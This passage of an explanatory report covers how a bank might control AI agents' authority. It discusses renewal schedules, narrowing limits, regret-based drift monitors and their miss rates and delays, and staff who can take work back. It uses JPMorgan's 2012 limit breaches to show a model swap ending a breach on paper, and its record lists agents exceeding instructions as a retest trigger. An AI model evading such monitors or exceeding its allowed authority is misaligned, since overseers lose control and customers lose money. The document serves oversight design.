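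The last item on the list is hard to apply because almost any model update can alter tested behaviour. Hsu and colleagues do not say which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting. The bank could keep a random set of 500 settled claims and run each new version on them. If no decision changes, the 95% upper bound on the share of changed decisions is 3/500, or 0.6%. That is still six times the error rate the bank expects of the agent, so a clean run is enough to justify restarting the agent cautiously, but not yet to restore its full limit.

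Monthly renewal also takes a lot of work. A bank with 125 agents would have to make 1,500 renewals a year. If only 25 of those agents move money, the bank could renew them monthly and the others twice a year, which would reduce the total to 500.

A month also adds little evidence about rare cases. The refund agent proposes only about 20 refunds a week above $2,000, so its error rate on them will be almost as uncertain in February as in January. A monthly renewal should mainly check for changes, including changes in the model version, the agent's access, its mix of cases and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

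Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless the firm reasserts or revalidates it. Reasserting a Profile could mean only signing it again, so a bank that adopts this option should require new information each time. An agent can still change between checks, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk will remain.

### Authority that shrinks and recovers

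Shajari proposes that software recalculate an agent's authority whenever relevant conditions change. The firm sets a ceiling, and below it the agent's authority depends on the evidence that currently applies. The authority narrows when evidence stops applying and can recover, though never above the ceiling, when the firm restores or replaces that evidence.

A firm might narrow an AI agent's authority even when the agent's model, strategy and tools have not changed. Suppose a firm tested a trading agent in ordinary markets and let it trade alone, but after a severe disruption the firm's assumptions about volatility and liquidity no longer hold. The firm might then restrict the agent to smaller positions, require it to ask for approval or let it only make recommendations.

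A lower limit also has to apply to actions already under way. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and places it in a queue. The trading limit then falls, which creates version 42. A checkpoint just before execution rejects the order because its version is out of date, and the agent has to request authorisation again. Without such a check, a $1,800 refund authorised a minute before the ceiling fell to $500 would still go out.

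Some changes narrow one part of an agent's authority and widen another. A bank might lower the agent's refund ceiling from $2,000 to $1,000 while extending its authority to business customers. Shajari treats the old and new authority as incomparable, since neither contains the other. A bank should put the whole change through its procedure for widening authority, or people will learn to pair each new power with a small cut so they can use the quicker procedure for narrowing.

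Shajari tested the design in a single domain, with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software narrows authority and rejects stale orders as designed, but not that it would prevent losses at a real firm. The design also depends on someone recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. For example, if nobody recorded that the refund agent was tested without any claims from airline bankruptcies, the software will not react when an airline fails.

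### Watching for gradual change

An agent can also drift without any event that a bank could list. Some agents store lessons from past cases and change their own instructions as they work. Aldridge and Krawciw propose monitoring this kind of change by tracking how an agent's decisions vary with costs.

Suppose a firm has tested a trading agent that makes its orders slightly smaller when trading is expensive. If the agent starts cutting them sharply, it is no longer following the tested policy, even if it stays inside its position limit and its profits look healthy. The monitor measures this change using regret, which here means what the agent would lose, judged by its own objective, if it had to act on the expected trading cost instead of the actual one. Regret is zero if the agent ignores costs and large if it reacts strongly to them.

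If *c* is the cost and *z* is the agent's decision, then on average

0 ≤ regret ≤ −Cov(*c*, *z*).

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities move together. It is negative here because the agent trades less as costs rise, so the minus sign makes the bound positive. A firm can estimate the bound from its records of costs and decisions alone. If the agent responds in proportion to cost, regret is exactly half the bound. Otherwise, the firm has to replay decisions by rerunning the agent with different costs and everything else unchanged. For a rented agent, the supplier would have to allow this.

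Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a trading agent whose reaction to costs suddenly became six times as strong. The replay version raised an alarm after 7 periods, and the version that used only records raised one after 55.

Their fraud simulation, described earlier, was a harder test. Wrongful declines more than doubled in one group of customers, while the overall figures and total regret barely moved. Total regret never raised an alarm. The alarm came from a ratio that falls when an agent's mistakes change from borderline to confident. It crossed its trigger after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions, having fallen only from about 0.77 to 0.75.

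Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge several limitations. They used synthetic data and created the drift that the monitor found. The fraud version requires data on which payments were fraudulent, which banks often get only weeks later, when customers dispute them. The monitor missed 17% of weaker drifts at its most sensitive setting. Reducing its sensitivity to avoid false alarms raised the average delay in detecting the stronger drift from 18 batches to 35, and reducing it further made the monitor miss one drift in five.

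The method also assumes that the agent is optimising a fixed objective, which may not accurately describe a language model reading customers' letters. Because the monitor compares the agent with its approved baseline, it cannot detect unfairness that was already in that baseline.

A bank could start more simply by rerunning the same 500 settled claims through the refund agent every week, counting the decisions that change, and tracking refusals and referrals separately for each customer group. This would miss subtle drift, but staff would understand what an alarm meant.

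### How JPMorgan revised a limit under pressure

These triggers fail if the firm responds to a breach by changing the limit or the way it measures risk. JPMorgan did both in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, went on to lose $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses in March 2013, and the subcommittee's chairman told reporters that the operation had "ignored limits on risk-taking" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

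One of the main limits was on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan set the estimate at a level that it expected losses to exceed on only one day in 20. The subcommittee's report gives this sequence:

1. In mid-January 2012, the office's VaR went above its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days in a row.
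2. Senior managers approved a temporary increase until the end of the month, to $105 million for the office and $140 million for the bank. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved the bank's increase.
3. Just before the increase expired, the office adopted a new VaR model. Its measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the office had not halved its positions.
4. The traders kept buying and selling. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.
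5. In May the bank withdrew the model. It restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from $67 million.

VaR was only one of the limits involved. In the first four months of the year, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, or about four times per trading day. Common Dreams (2013) quotes the report's finding that the breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit".

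Dimon told the subcommittee that a breach should prompt a conversation, not an automatic freeze, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The subcommittee found few emails, messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense. When another of the bank's measures projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, a senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage".

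Analysts at the bank believed that the old VaR model overstated the risk, and a firm should be free to replace a bad model. But the office rushed to replace the model while in breach of its limit, and the change ended the breach. JPMorgan's own review later found that staff ran the new model by copying data between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller.

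If the bank had run both models side by side and enforced the limit on the old one until someone independent had explained why their results differed, the office would still have been in breach in February. If the temporary increase had required a plan for cutting the positions, the office would have been expected to reduce them by the time the increase expired. And if a set number of breaches had automatically stopped the traders from adding to their positions, most of the growth to $157 billion could not have happened.

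The comparison with agents is weaker in other respects. The traders already held positions that they could not sell quickly without driving down the price, so even a strict limit in January would have left the bank exposed to losses. A bank that stops a refund agent has no position to unwind. The traders also understated their losses, whereas a refund agent has no bonus to protect by misreporting, although its owner may. VaR is an estimate, while a payment system can read the amount of a refund directly.

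The case is therefore most useful for limits that depend on a measurement. If the refund agent breached its error trigger, its owner could propose that a wrong refund no longer count as an error when the merchant later repays the bank. The reported error rate would fall even though the agent was making the same mistakes. A bank should not allow a change of definition while a breach is open.

Temporary exceptions need the same care. The two-week exception for a bankrupt airline's customers, described earlier, gives the agent more authority just when claims least resemble those it was tested on. It is defensible because a separate check verifies each ticket and a separate cap limits the total. When the exception ends, the ordinary ceiling should return automatically. Refunds paid under the exception should not count as evidence for a higher permanent ceiling, because a verified ticket is much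 easier to judge than a typical claim.

### Quick to narrow, slow to widen

A bank should narrow limits on weak evidence but widen them only on strong evidence. For example, lowering the refund agent's ceiling from $2,000 to $500 would send staff about 280 more refunds a week, at a cost of $6 each. If there is no fault, keeping the lower ceiling for two weeks would cost the bank about $3,400. If there is a fault and the bank waits, fraudsters might use up the $50,000 daily cap for two days before anyone confirms it, and the bank would lose $50,000 after recovering half. It should therefore narrow the limit if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 7%.

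However, this asymmetry can keep an agent's limit too low for much of the time. Suppose a false alarm narrows the limit after ten months on average, and the bank requires three months of new evidence before raising it. The agent would spend 3 months in every 13, or 23% of the time, under an unnecessarily low limit. If the bank could restore the old limit two weeks after a false alarm, the figure would be about 5%.

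The bank can avoid much of this cost by using a faster procedure to restore a limit than to raise it to a new level. The earlier evidence still applies if the agent hasn't changed and a broken dashboard caused the alarm. But if developers had to repair the agent, much of that evidence describes the old version, so the bank should gather more.

Strict triggers may also discourage reporting. A manager who loses authority after every incident has a reason to report the next one as a misunderstanding. The bank should therefore base as many triggers as it can on system logs and random checks, and fewer on the judgement of people who want the agent to keep working.

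### Staff who can take the work back

The 7% figure depends on staff being available to review the extra 280 refunds a week. Suspending the agent completely would require far more people, because staff would have to decide every claim from the beginning. If each of the agent's 2,400 daily payments took a person 12 minutes, the work would take 480 hours a day, or about 69 people working seven hours each.

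Suppose the bank has kept only 20 people who can do the job. They could settle 700 claims a day, and the queue would grow by 1,700 a day. After five working days, a new claim would wait about 12 working days. That would break Regulation E's usual 10-day deadline for disputed transfers unless the bank gave provisional credits. A manager who knew this would hesitate to stop the agent, so a lack of staff also makes the off switch less useful.

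The 20 people may also be out of practice. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how quickly someone acknowledges a handover, how long that person takes to gain competent control, what information comes with the case and what the agent does during the delay.

A bank could keep people in practice by giving them a random tenth of all claims, which would be 240 a day, or about seven people's work. This would also let the bank keep comparing employees with the agent. The bank could switch the agent off for a day each quarter to test its plan for working without it. During a real suspension, the bank could refund the smallest first-time claims under a fixed rule and issue provisional credits for the rest, which would give staff longer to investigate them.

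The bank should count these people when it estimates what the agent saves. It should also plan for several departments needing help at once, since a bad update to a shared model could stop 40 agents on the same morning. If the bank can't afford enough trained staff to meet its legal deadlines, it should give the agent a smaller share of the work.

The bank can often take a smaller step than complete suspension, such as a $500 ceiling, a $150 ceiling or approval of every refund. This lets it respond to a weak warning without creating a long queue. The FSB draft notes that such measures may be only temporary, until the firm deals with the underlying problem. If the firm plans no repair, a narrower limit can easily become permanent.

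### A revision record for the refund agent

The bank should write all of this down when it changes a limit, because people will later remember the new number better than the doubts about it. The one-page record below, with invented dates, covers the increase from $500 to $2,000 and includes the part of the request that the bank refused.

One of its triggers lowers the ceiling if staff find two errors in four weeks. They will check a third of the refunds between $500 and $2,000 after payment, or about 93 a week. At the error rate reviewers have found so far, staff would find at least two errors in four weeks only about 4% of the time. If the true rate rose to 1%, they would do so 89% of the time.

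| Entry | Refund agent: ceiling on one unreviewed refund |
|---|---|
| Request | 14 December 2026. The head of card disputes asks to raise the ceiling from $500 to $3,000. |
| Evidence | 13 weeks of reviewed proposals, all from one model version. $500–$1,000: 2 errors in 2,600. $1,000–$2,000: 1 in 1,040. $2,000–$3,000: none in 260. Reviewers catch 80% of planted errors. |
| Challenge | The risk function objects that 260 cases are too few, since the error rate above $2,000 could be as high as 1.44%. It expects fraudsters to notice the new ceiling. The evidence includes no airline bankruptcy. |
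| Decision | $2,000, approved by the risk function. Refunds between $500 and $2,000 may total at most $50,000 a day. People continue to review everything above $2,000. |
| Start and expiry | 4 January to 1 February 2027. If nobody renews the approval, the ceiling returns to $500. |
| Triggers for suspension | A payment to the wrong account; a payment above the ceiling; failure of the software that checks payments. |
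| Triggers for narrowing | To $500: two errors in four weeks of checks, or two days in one week on which refunds reach the daily cap. To $150: an unannounced change of model. |
| Triggers for a retest | A planned model or tool update; a doubling of overrides; a supplier's report of agents exceeding instructions. |
| Rollback plan | The employee on duty lowers the ceiling in the payment system, which cancels unused authorisations above the new amount. Two named reviewers take the extra 280 refunds a week if the ceiling returns to $500. For a lower ceiling or a suspension, the bank calls in its trained reserve. Staff recheck payments made since the fault began. |
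| Outcome | To complete by 1 February: errors, losses, false alarms, customers' waiting times and any trigger that staff missed or overrode. |
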